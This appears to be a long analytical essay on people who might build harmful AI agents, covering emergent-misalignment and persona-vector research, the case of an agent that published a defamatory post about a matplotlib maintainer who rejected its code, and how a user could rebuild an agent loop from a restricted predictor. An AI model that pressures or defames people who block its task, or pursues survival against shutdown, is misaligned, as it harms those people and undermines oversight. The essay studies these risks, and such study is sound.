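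Performance on real work is clearly worse than on METR's tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 about its own research. Agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares company data like this with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's.

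Agents also remain weak at tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. A harmful agent that breaks into a computer can usually check whether it has got in, but one meant to destroy a man's reputation has much less evidence of whether it is succeeding and will probably waste a good deal of effort.

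So the loop is far from reliable, but a malicious builder may not need it to be. An employer can't use an assistant for important work if it fails half the time, but a fraudster whose agent succeeds with one person in five has about a 99% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. Poor reliability therefore protects a single chosen target better than it protects the public.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

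Gwern argues that tools will tend to become agents even if nobody has bad intentions, partly for economic reasons. By Amdahl's law, a slow step in a process limits how much speeding up the other steps can help. If a human accounts for a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. In Gwern's example, a person who supervises a trading program accounts for half the delay in its decisions. A faster program can therefore at most double the firm's speed, while a competitor that removes the human doesn't have this limit.

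A person who works with a program slows it down and can eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a human and a program play as a team. Gwern describes how the human at first chose most of the moves and later picked among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Customers also mostly want the outcome, just as a driver who asks for directions mostly wants to reach her destination.

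Gwern also expects the best agent to be at least as intelligent as the best tool, even when the task is only to answer questions. An agent can do everything a tool can, since it can choose only to answer, and it can also choose what to learn from, which experiment to run and how long to think. This part of his argument is weaker. Language models acquired most of their general knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, which involves no action. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a score, then produced large gains in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the work. The evidence so far favours combining the two methods, but it does not show that a good predictor must be an agent.

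The economic part has held up well. Bengio and colleagues agree that competition between companies and between countries selects for more agentic systems, though they take this as a reason for global coordination. AISafety.info gives two early commercial examples, OpenAI's Operator and a feature of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, both able to operate a computer through its screen. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the site If Anyone Builds It, says companies build agents because doing so makes business sense and users want them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, and that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

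A malicious builder in 2026 can therefore start from a model that its developer has already trained to use tools, recover from errors and persist. He only has to supply a different goal, without first converting a question-answering system into an agent. The developer has probably also trained the model to refuse some goals, which makes refusal a bigger obstacle than a lack of agency. Commercial agents alone are enough to make Premise 2 true today. The conversion loop matters mainly if the leading companies stop selling agents, as Bengio hopes, and the builder has only a predictor to work with.

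### Would a world of predictors be harder to misuse?

A system trained only to predict may plan badly, which would be the first difficulty for someone building an agent from it. Its training did not include the results of its own actions. After one poor step, it may be in a situation unlike anything in its training data, and its next answer may be even worse. ChaosGPT is weak evidence for this, because the model it ran on, GPT-3.5, was poor at most other things as well as planning.

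This difficulty may not last, for two reasons. First, much human writing records people pursuing goals, so a model that predicts text well learns a lot about planning. Gwern thought this danger was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a 2020 model trained only on prediction, could imitate agents. Second, Scientist AI is meant to understand dangerous agents and predict what they would do, so somebody could ask it what a competent agent would do next.

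The other reason is that Scientist AI is meant to help design experiments, and choosing a good experiment means choosing an action to serve a purpose. A system that can do this well across all of science can probably also choose actions for other purposes. If it can't, it will be much less useful than its designers hope. The objection is therefore only partly right. A predictor would probably make a worse agent than an equally large model trained to act, but the gap should narrow as predictors improve, and LawZero aims to improve them.

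A provider could instead allow only factual questions, as LawZero has suggested for a public version. This would block the simplest form of the loop, but a user could rebuild it from facts. He would think of several possible actions himself, ask how likely each one is to lead to the result he wants, and take the best:

best action = the a that maximises P(goal reached | a, o₁, …, oₜ, data)

None of these questions is a request for advice. The traveller in Lisbon could ask how likely she is to reach Porto by noon if she takes the 8:30, and then ask the same about the coach. A provider could refuse every question about the consequences of a user's own actions, but doctors and engineers need those answers, and guardrails depend on them too.

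Rebuilding the loop like this takes extra work. With five candidates at each of 100 steps, the user asks 500 questions instead of perhaps 100. That covers only one step ahead, and comparing every possible sequence of three steps takes 5³ = 125 questions. He also has to come up with good candidates, which is often the hard part. However, he could leave that to a weaker agent running on his own computer and use the restricted system to choose among its ideas. A very capable predictor then makes a mediocre agent more dangerous without ever proposing an action.

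Bengio and colleagues also propose a restriction under which the system is asked only for predictions about an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence. This prevents it from steering events through its own forecasts, as a published election forecast might. It would not prevent misuse, because a user can still read the answer and act on it. For a general system, restricting the questions can only make misuse slower and easier to notice.

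Requiring a human to ask for every step limits fast or widespread harm, but does little to prevent slow harm to a few people. At two minutes per exchange, 100 steps take three hours and 20 minutes. That is far too slow for trading shares, and a serious handicap for someone attacking a network whose defenders respond within minutes. One person also can't type questions about a thousand victims at once. But the delay would hardly inconvenience a man who has spent weeks planning to ruin his former business partner. The limits on speed and scale also disappear once someone replaces the human with a scaffold. Providers can make that harder by limiting how many questions a customer asks, unless the model is open-weight.

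## Human-like goals and how a builder gives them to an agent

A builder has to give a working agent a goal, and some goals are much more dangerous than others. Suppose the builder tells it to steal one file from a company's server. Once the agent has the file, nothing else it could do would serve the goal, so it stops. Now suppose the builder tells it to survive, to win more admirers than its rivals, or to take revenge for an insult. These goals have no obvious end, because someone could still switch the agent off tomorrow, a new rival can always appear, and a victim who fights back gives the agent a new reason for revenge.

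To see the difference, treat each goal as a score that the agent tries to raise:

theft: score = 1 if the agent has obtained the file, otherwise 0

survival: score = number of days the agent has been running

The thief can't score more than 1, so after the theft it loses nothing if someone shuts it down. The survivor's score can always rise. If someone shuts it down on day 10 when it could have run for 1,000 days, it misses out on 990 points. A thief that hasn't found the file yet also has a reason to avoid shutdown, but only until it succeeds. If its goal were instead to make sure that its owner *keeps* the file, it might guard the copy indefinitely.

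Survival, status and revenge are human-like goals, but people also have things that limit how far they pursue them. An angry man gets tired, worries about prison and usually calms down. A goal in a text file doesn't fade, so if a man tells an agent in January to take revenge on his former business partner, the scaffold will still be putting that instruction into every prompt in June, even if he has forgiven his partner by then.

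### Does a harmful agent need such goals?

Most harmful agents could do without human-like goals. A fraudster's agent only has to collect payments, and a blackmailer's agent can stop when the victim pays. Ordinary goals can also produce some of the same behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown, since staying switched on helps with almost any task. Bengio compares misaligned AI to corporations, which people set up to make a profit within the law. A corporation can come to put its survival above the law, and so pollute and pay the fine.

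A criminal who wants money has a reason to avoid giving an agent human-like goals, because an agent that values its own survival may not obey him. These goals therefore affect whether an agent does harm less than they affect how long the harm lasts and how hard the agent is to stop. Bengio considers the most dangerous case to be an entity whose main goal is to survive and reproduce, because it no longer depends on anyone else's purposes.

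If an agent built on a language model is told to want revenge and behaves that way consistently enough, it has revenge as a goal by the earlier definition, even if the model is only playing a character.

In practice, the agent's consistency matters most. A character described in a prompt lasts only as long as the scaffold keeps supplying the description, whereas a goal trained into the weights doesn't depend on the prompt. A model playing a villain may also do what villains do in stories, which is often a poor way to get what they want. ChaosGPT tweeted about a nuclear bomb, while a person who seriously wanted to destroy humanity would probably have kept quiet. But a more capable model could presumably play a villain who does the same.

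### Human aims in human text

Language models learn from text that people wrote for their own purposes, such as collecting rent or winning votes. Stuart Russell argues that a model trained to imitate such text may acquire those purposes too, because pursuing them is part of what it imitates. Bengio and colleagues add that an AI with ordinary human failings could do far more damage than a person with them, partly because it could run many copies of itself and share information among them very quickly.

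Some evidence suggests that models pick up human characters this way. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They used the models' activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text, to map how the roles differ. In all three models, the main dimension ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and analyst. The Assistant, the helpful character that developers train a model to play, was close to the reviewers and analysts.

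Lu and colleagues also studied a version of one model that its developer had not yet trained to be an assistant. They ran the same role-played answers through it and found nearly identical dimensions. The range of characters therefore probably comes from human text, and later training mostly selects one of them.

This supports only part of Russell's argument. The training text comes from millions of people who want incompatible things, and a model that can predict what both a miser and a saint would write need not have the goals of either. Imitation seems to give a model the ability to pursue almost any human aim. Normally the developer determines which one it pursues, but a malicious builder can do so instead by training the model further or telling it which character to play.

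### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change a model's character much more broadly than its training examples suggest. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, answered with code that had security flaws (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The trained model gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

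The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues picked those eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is still high for a model whose training examples never mentioned hurting anyone.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that the effect did not appear in the control models, which were trained either on secure code or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Flawed code alone therefore wasn't enough to cause it. The affected model seems to have learned about the sort of character who would slip flawed code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

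Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, looked for that character inside GPT-4o. They first showed that training a model on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect as training it on insecure code. When a user said he needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. They broke the model's activations down into 2.1 million features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text, and compared them before and after fine-tuning. They called the feature with the strongest effect on misalignment the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

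This is the best evidence that fine-tuning can bring out a human-like character that a model learned from human text. The character isn't necessarily competent, though. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the feature, the model answered like a comically evil character. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the effect of the fine-tuning.

### Persona vectors

Researchers at Anthropic took a more direct approach in 2025 with persona vectors. They gave a model instructions to be evil, then instructions to be kind, and subtracted the average activations:

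evil vector = average activations when told to be evil − average activations when told to be kind

The result is a direction inside the network that corresponds to a character trait. The researchers found that narrow fine-tuning can move a model along such directions, which would explain how a few thousand examples about one subject can change its overall manner. Lu and colleagues used a similar method to build their map of characters.

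Developers can use these measurements to detect changes in a model's character. Lu and colleagues simulated a conversation between a model and a user in emotional distress. The model's activations moved steadily away from the Assistant, and it eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within the normal range reduced such behaviour without making the model less capable. Conversations about the model's own nature also caused drift, while coding and other well-defined tasks kept it in character.

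Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant. This is a problem for developers, but it may also hinder malicious builders. If a sad conversation can pull a model out of a character that a company spent months training, the model can probably also slip out of one that a builder described in a paragraph. An agent told to plot revenge might drift back towards the Assistant while writing code all day, though Lu and colleagues didn't test this.

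### What the 2026 studies changed

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that fine-tuning replaces a model's whole character with an evil one. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how similar each of 822 test questions was to the training examples. The less similar a question was, the less evil the model's answer was after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73. Changing the format of the training examples but not their content cut the effect by about half on average.

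They also tested models that were evil only because they were prompted to be, and these did not show the pattern at all. So playing a character does seem to differ from being trained into bad behaviour. A builder who wants an agent that is malicious about everything may get closer by describing one in a prompt than by training a model on a narrow set of bad examples.

Emergent misalignment is also less universal than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and tested how they completed 240 neutral sentences. Only two models became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, completed a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, it answered "end the friendship", but after training on insecure code, it described tracking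 the person down with a gun and making them beg before shooting them. None of the training examples mentioned betrayal, so this is one of the clearest examples in the experiments of a model acquiring a desire for revenge.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four models tested, including two open models with more than 200 billion parameters. This is consistent with the effect depending on model size, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues produced the effect in models with 14 to 32 billion parameters using data that included bad medical and financial advice.

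Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task before they became misaligned, so a developer could usually avoid the problem by stopping training early. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that in most of their tests, misalignment grew as the model learned the training data better. Changing the training schedule didn't produce a model that learned bad financial advice equally well and stayed harmless otherwise. Whichever result holds up, a malicious builder has no reason to stop early, so early stopping protects only developers who want to avoid misalignment.

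The builder might still not get the behaviour he wants. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 sets of training data and separately scored eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. Narrow fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to give an agent a specific aim, such as revenge on a particular man. Researchers still disagree about why narrow fine-tuning causes broader misalignment.

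These experiments also mostly measure what models write in answer to a single question. If a model writes that it would like to rule the world, that doesn't show it would pursue this goal for even a few hours. The results show that people can easily bring out human-like hostility in some large models, even by accident, but they are much weaker evidence about lasting goals.

### Writing the goal down

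The easiest way to give an agent a goal is to describe it in ordinary language. Bengio expected in 2023 that this would let almost anyone give an AI a harmful goal, even if the AI understood it imperfectly. He also expected hackers to write their own standing instructions for open models. A 2024 paper in *Philosophy & Technology* likewise notes that making goals easier to set also helps malicious people.

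Many agents now have a file that describes their character and purpose, which the scaffold supplies to the model at the start of each session. The file can also serve as a memory, so that the character persists from one day to the next. In February 2026, one such file contributed to an attack on a man's reputation.

### MJ Rathbun

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. An AI agent using the name "MJ Rathbun" sent the project a small change meant to make the code run faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a scaffold released only weeks earlier. Shambaugh rejected the change because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions. He had also reserved the problem for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to fix it himself.

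On 11 February the agent published a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. The agent had researched his background, and it accused him of prejudice and of "gatekeeping", meaning keeping outsiders away from the project. It then linked to the post in the discussion of its code and told him, "Judge the code, not the coder." In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes the post as defamatory and notes that it contained invented facts.

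About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw about the attack took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story in an article that attributed quotes to him that an AI had made up, and had to retract it. Meanwhile, the matplotlib developers decided the change was too fragile to be worth making, so they wouldn't have accepted it from a human either.

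The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a "social experiment". According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he wanted to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to free software. He had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific programs, keep a blog about its work, and schedule its own activity. He switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. He said he did not order the attack or read it before the agent published it. His messages were usually a few words long, and when the agent asked him about comments on its work, he generally told it to respond without asking him. After it reported the angry reaction, he told it to act more professionally and left it running for another six days.

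He also published the agent's character file, called its "soul". The file described the agent as important and a "scientific programming God". The agent was supposed to have strong opinions, champion free speech, never let humans or other AIs bully or intimidate it, and not stand down if it was right. Under the heading of the only real rule, the file prohibited being an asshole and leaking private information, and added that "everything else is fair game."

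The file describes a proud character who treats opposition as bullying, and a rejection would provoke such a character. Nothing in the file mentions revenge or harming anyone, and Shambaugh found none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training. The human-like goal here was something like status, and the operator may not have thought of it as a goal.

Another explanation is that the agent attacked Shambaugh as a way of doing its job, which was to get code accepted. He was blocking this, and a public attack might have pressured him into giving in. The agent's later behaviour fits this explanation at least as well as it fits a grudge. It apologised, launched no other attacks, and went on offering code to other projects, whereas a person-like agent with revenge as a lasting goal would have attacked Shambaugh again.

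### Malice or carelessness?

The operator's story may be false. He is anonymous, and no outsider has seen his messages to the agent. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this on its own, but noted that an operator could easily prompt one to do it while staying in full control. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists neither the operator's identity nor the underlying model.

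Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. The agent's activity log supports the first explanation. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in. It had also researched and written its long posts faster than a person could. But the log can't show whether someone sent the agent an instruction during those hours.

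It is unclear who gave the agent its character. Some lines in the file that described it have spelling mistakes that suggest a human wrote them. Others read like AI writing, and the agent had instructions inviting it to revise the file as it learned who it was. The operator said he didn't know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have picked up some of its ideas there. If so, nobody deliberately made it proud. An agent that can edit its own description can acquire human-like goals that nobody chose.

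If the operator's account is true, he was careless rather than malicious, because he didn't intend any harm. He gave an agent a combative character, a blog and almost no supervision. Leaving it running for six days after he knew what it had done was more careless still, because ignorance was by then a weaker excuse than it had been for the first post.

The case is still relevant to malice because a person who wanted an attack could have set up the same agent. He could write a file describing a character who is quick to take offence, send the agent to people likely to turn it down, and wait. He could then truthfully say that he neither ordered nor read what it published. A more openly hostile file would presumably produce worse attacks more reliably, but the model would also be more likely to refuse.

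### Builders who want a creature

Some builders want a human-like agent for its own sake. In his 2023 post on rogue AI, Bengio describes researchers attracted by the idea of building entities with emotions, a human appearance and even consciousness. He compares them to scientists in horror stories who feel like parents to their creations, and notes that these stories usually end badly.

The fascination with building person-like agents has spread beyond laboratories. OpenClaw's default character file includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Anyone who installs the software and leaves the file unchanged has started to build a person-like agent, whether or not they care about the idea. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun seems to have cared a little, since in his public apology he also addressed the agent by name and told it that "we had good intentions".

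A few people would like such beings to replace humanity. Most enthusiasts presumably wish nobody any harm, but they still tend to want features that make an agent hard to stop. An agent that doesn't mind being switched off seems less alive than one that does, so a hobbyist who wants a lifelike agent has a reason to make it fear death. The hobbyist may also be reluctant to switch it off. A company selling an accounting agent has no similar reason to make it fear death or to keep it running.

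Enthusiasts may also do much of a malicious builder's work. Giving an agent a steady character, a long memory and a wish to keep running is harder than giving it a person to target. If a hobbyist works out the harder part and publishes the files, someone who wants revenge can copy them and add the name of their target.

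## Who would build a harmful agent, and how many such people it takes

Premise 3 is that someone with access to capable AI wants a harmful agent. This is clearly true for ordinary crime, because fraud and blackmail make money and criminals already use AI for both. It is less obvious for catastrophe, because very few people want to kill millions, and most who do would probably be bad at it. The risk of catastrophe depends on how many people have access to a capable agent, what share of them would use it to try to cause one, and how often they would succeed.

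### What different builders want

*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists eleven kinds of people and organisations that might want a malevolent AI, including armies, monopolists, doomsday cults, and safety researchers who need a dangerous system to justify their funding. The list is guesswork, but a builder's motive affects what sort of agent they would want.

A builder who wants money needs an obedient agent. Pistono and Yampolskiy suggest that criminals would also value an agent as a proxy that takes on the risk and the responsibility. A fraudster may need an agent that seems like a person, for example to a victim who thinks she is in love with it, but will want it to drop her as soon as her money runs out.

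Governments that want an advantage over other states also mostly need obedient agents, although a threat can be more convincing if nobody can call it off. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which leaders try to look tough by programming their drone fleets to attack automatically when someone crosses a "red line". One side's attack crosses the other side's red line, and the drones keep fighting while the people they were defending die out. None of these leaders wanted to kill everyone, but they gave up some control over their weapons because it helped them in negotiations.

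Terrorists usually have a particular enemy and want to choose their targets, so an obedient agent suits them too. But a group whose members expect to be in prison soon might want an agent that can continue without them.

Someone who wants to end humanity has a stronger reason to want an independent agent, because he won't be alive to give the last instructions. He may see obedience as a weakness, since he could lose his nerve and call the agent off. He would want it to persist and protect itself, but he wouldn't necessarily care whether it had a personality. Critch and Tsimerman mention the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement of 1991 as a group that openly favoured extinction. But the movement wants people to stop having children voluntarily, so it is poor evidence that anyone wants to kill people.

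Of the people in this list, only those who want AI to replace humanity would want a person-like agent for its own sake, and they might regard an obedient one as a slave. They might not have to build an agent themselves. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, suggests that "machine rights fighters" could help an AI escape from a laboratory because they believe all intelligent beings should be free.

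Builders with the most common motives would therefore want an obedient agent, which is also the kind companies are trying to build. Far fewer would want an agent that nobody can stop.

### Bengio's argument about means

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio argues that the fastest route to a rogue AI is for someone with the necessary skills and equipment to build one on purpose. He calls such people "genocidal humans". Their motives could include anger about an injustice, hatred rooted in racism or a cult, sociopathy, or a psychotic episode. People like this have always existed, but the harm they do has been limited because they are fairly rare and an individual generally has no means of causing a catastrophe. A public recipe for a rogue AI would give them the means, especially if the code and hardware were easy to get.

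Bengio contrasts rogue AI with nuclear weapons. Building a bomb takes a great deal of money and expertise, and each bomb destroys only a city or a region. Someone with a rogue AI wouldn't need a plan, because they could ask it to find a way to kill most of humanity. Bengio adds in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that anyone can download software without a licence.

The argument is sound if many people can use the recipe. If running a superintelligent system takes a large data centre, most people who could follow the recipe will work for companies and governments. An angry individual with only a laptop won't be able to follow it until the hardware gets much cheaper or the software much more efficient.

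Yampolskiy argues that AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against. He reasons that a malicious designer can include every unsafe feature that other designers include by mistake. He also points out that harm a designer intends can't be dismissed as a side effect of bad design, which is how some sceptics explain away the dangers of AI.

Yampolskiy is right about the sceptics. But his main argument shows only that the worst deliberate system could be at least as bad as the worst accidental one. Some accidental faults, such as a tendency to misread instructions, would also hinder a murderer. Large companies will probably have the most capable systems, so an accident could involve a much more capable agent than any malicious builder has. His claim is more convincing about defence. A company that learns of a fault in its agent usually wants to fix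 it, while a malicious builder will try to get around any fix.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the worry about destructive individuals in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far most of the balls have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

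The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

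- States can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. One person couldn't easily destroy civilisation, because he would have to carry hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught. But Bostrom thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city, out of hatred, for extortion, or just to see what would happen.

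A more destructive technology can be a black ball even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, one success would be enough to cause catastrophe, and Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably end within a few years. Harmful agents could resemble either example, depending on what they can do. Unlike a bomb, an agent can also be copied, so one builder could cause many incidents.

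Bostrom treats harm encouraged by ordinary incentives as a separate problem. If only one actor in a million would launch a nuclear first strike when able to, he wouldn't be very alarmed that a handful of actors had the ability. He would worry if a first strike appealed to normal people, for example because they feared the enemy would strike first. The size of the apocalyptic residual therefore matters mostly when a great many people have the means.

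Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the Vulnerable World Hypothesis is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) describes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to develop capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the default condition. Nielsen sees a range of positions between the two. He also argues that the laws of physics alone don't settle the question, because the damage a pathogen does, for example, depends on people's immune systems.

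### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is one of the clearest real examples of an apocalyptic residual. It began as a yoga studio in the 1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that he and his followers would avert the apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues studied the cult's weapons programmes with the help of insiders. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995.

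The cult seems to have turned to mass violence after the 1990 parliamentary election, in which it spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. That year it sprayed large amounts of what it hoped was a deadly toxin from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities didn't notice. In 1993 it tried again with anthrax, but apparently had only a harmless vaccine strain. It also bought land in Australia, hoping to mine uranium, and sent members to Serbia to read about earthquake machines.

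Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons worked better than its biological ones. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

Bleek writes that about a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the attacks and murders, while ordinary members often helped without knowing it. The dozen were roughly one in 800 members, although most of the others never had to decide whether to take part. Japan had about 125 million people, so the dozen were about one in ten million of the population. They could still do great harm because the cult brought them together and gave them money, buildings and staff.

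The cult Aum can't show how common such people are, because it is a single case and researchers study it for being so unusual. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk* argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because the technology was too difficult, and that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology became widely available. Aum fits the first claim, since it had the motive and the money but lacked the ability. The second claim doesn't follow from the rarity of attacks, because they would also be rare if hardly anyone wanted to carry them out.

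### Surveys of the "need for chaos"

Political psychologists have tried to measure destructive wishes directly. In *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) define the need for chaos as a wish to tear down the existing order so that something new can begin. In eight surveys totaling 10,921 Americans, they found that this need arises mostly in people who crave status and feel that society has pushed them aside.

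Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, in *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, surveyed 12,250 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in late 2018 and early 2019. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements including "I think society should be burned to the ground" and one describing an occasional urge to destroy beautiful things. The researchers then used a statistical method to sort respondents into four groups by their pattern of answers.

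| Group | US | UK | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Chaos: disagreed with nearly everything | 69% | 70% | 66% | 60% |
| Rebuilders: wanted to tear down institutions and start again | 10% | 13% | 8% | 11% |
| Medium Chaos: answered near the middle | 17% | 15% | 16% | 21% |
| High Chaos: agreed with nearly everything | 5% | 3% | 10% | 8% |

The United States has about 260 million adults, so 5% would be 13 million people. If even one in a thousand of them tried to destroy society each year, there would be 13,000 attempts annually. There are plainly fewer than that, so most people who agree with these statements never act on them.

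Some respondents may not mean their answers. Arceneaux and colleagues found that people in the Medium Chaos group tended to admit that they didn't take surveys seriously. The High Chaos group could also include such people, because agreeing with a statement always counts towards chaos, so anyone who agrees with every statement ends up there.

The totals also depend on where researchers set the cutoff. *A "Need for Chaos" and the Sharing of Hostile Political Rumors*, an early paper on the subject, found that up to 40% of Americans had chaotic motives to some degree. Brewminate's *Burn It Down* describes a later survey of 1,600 Americans in which less than 15% scored high.

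Fitz, Stecula and colleagues (2025), in *Mindset to gain?*, note that researchers don't know whether people act on the willingness they express in these surveys. They also cite evidence that abstract questions exaggerate support for political violence. In two experiments, they asked 2,704 and 3,002 Americans to choose between a safe and a risky budget deal. People with a high need for chaos took more risks when the question was about saving jobs, but avoided risk when it was about losing them. So they didn't always pick the option that might do the most damage, though choosing a budget deal is very different from deciding to kill someone.

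Petersen and colleagues cite studies that link some shooting rampages to long-standing feelings of rejection in people with antisocial personalities. Because these studies start with a few killers, they can't show how many people with the same feelings never hurt anyone. Neither these studies nor the surveys that find millions of people with a destructive attitude show what share of people would use a catastrophic weapon if they had one.

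### The access calculation

Since nobody knows that share, we can only try out different values. As an illustration, suppose that 10 million people have access to an agent capable of causing a catastrophe. One in a million of them is willing to use it that way, and each willing person has a 1% chance of succeeding in any year. Ten people are then willing, and the chance that at least one succeeds within the year is

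1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

or about 10%. If nothing changes for ten years, it rises to about 63%.

More generally, let N be the number of people with access, w the share who are willing, and s each willing person's yearly chance of success:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − ws)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e⁻ᴺʷˢ

The risk depends only on N × w × s, the average number of successes per year. Giving ten times as many people access therefore has the same effect as making people ten times more willing or ten times more competent.

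| Change to the example | Average successes per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 million people have access | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 people have access | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| One in 100,000 is willing | 1 | 63% |
| One in 10 million is willing | 0.01 | 1% |
| Each has a 10% chance of success | 1 | 63% |
| Each has a 0.1% chance of success | 0.01 | 1% |

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) uses a similar two-parameter model to estimate how long a civilisation would last if biotechnology let thousands or millions of individuals end it. In the original example above, the average wait is ten years.

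Uncertainty about w can raise the estimated risk. Suppose that w is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in 10 million. The risk is 63% at the first value and 1% at the second, which averages 32%, about three times the risk at one in a million. Bengio similarly recommends averaging over the possible values instead of settling on one.

Bengio also says that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability of catastrophe by almost as much. This matches the table, where cutting access from 10 million people to 10,000 reduces the risk from about 10% to 0.01%. But the same cut reduces the risk by a smaller factor if access starts out very wide. With a billion users, a success within the year is almost certain, and cutting access to a million users lowers the risk to 1%, a reduction by a factor of only about 100.

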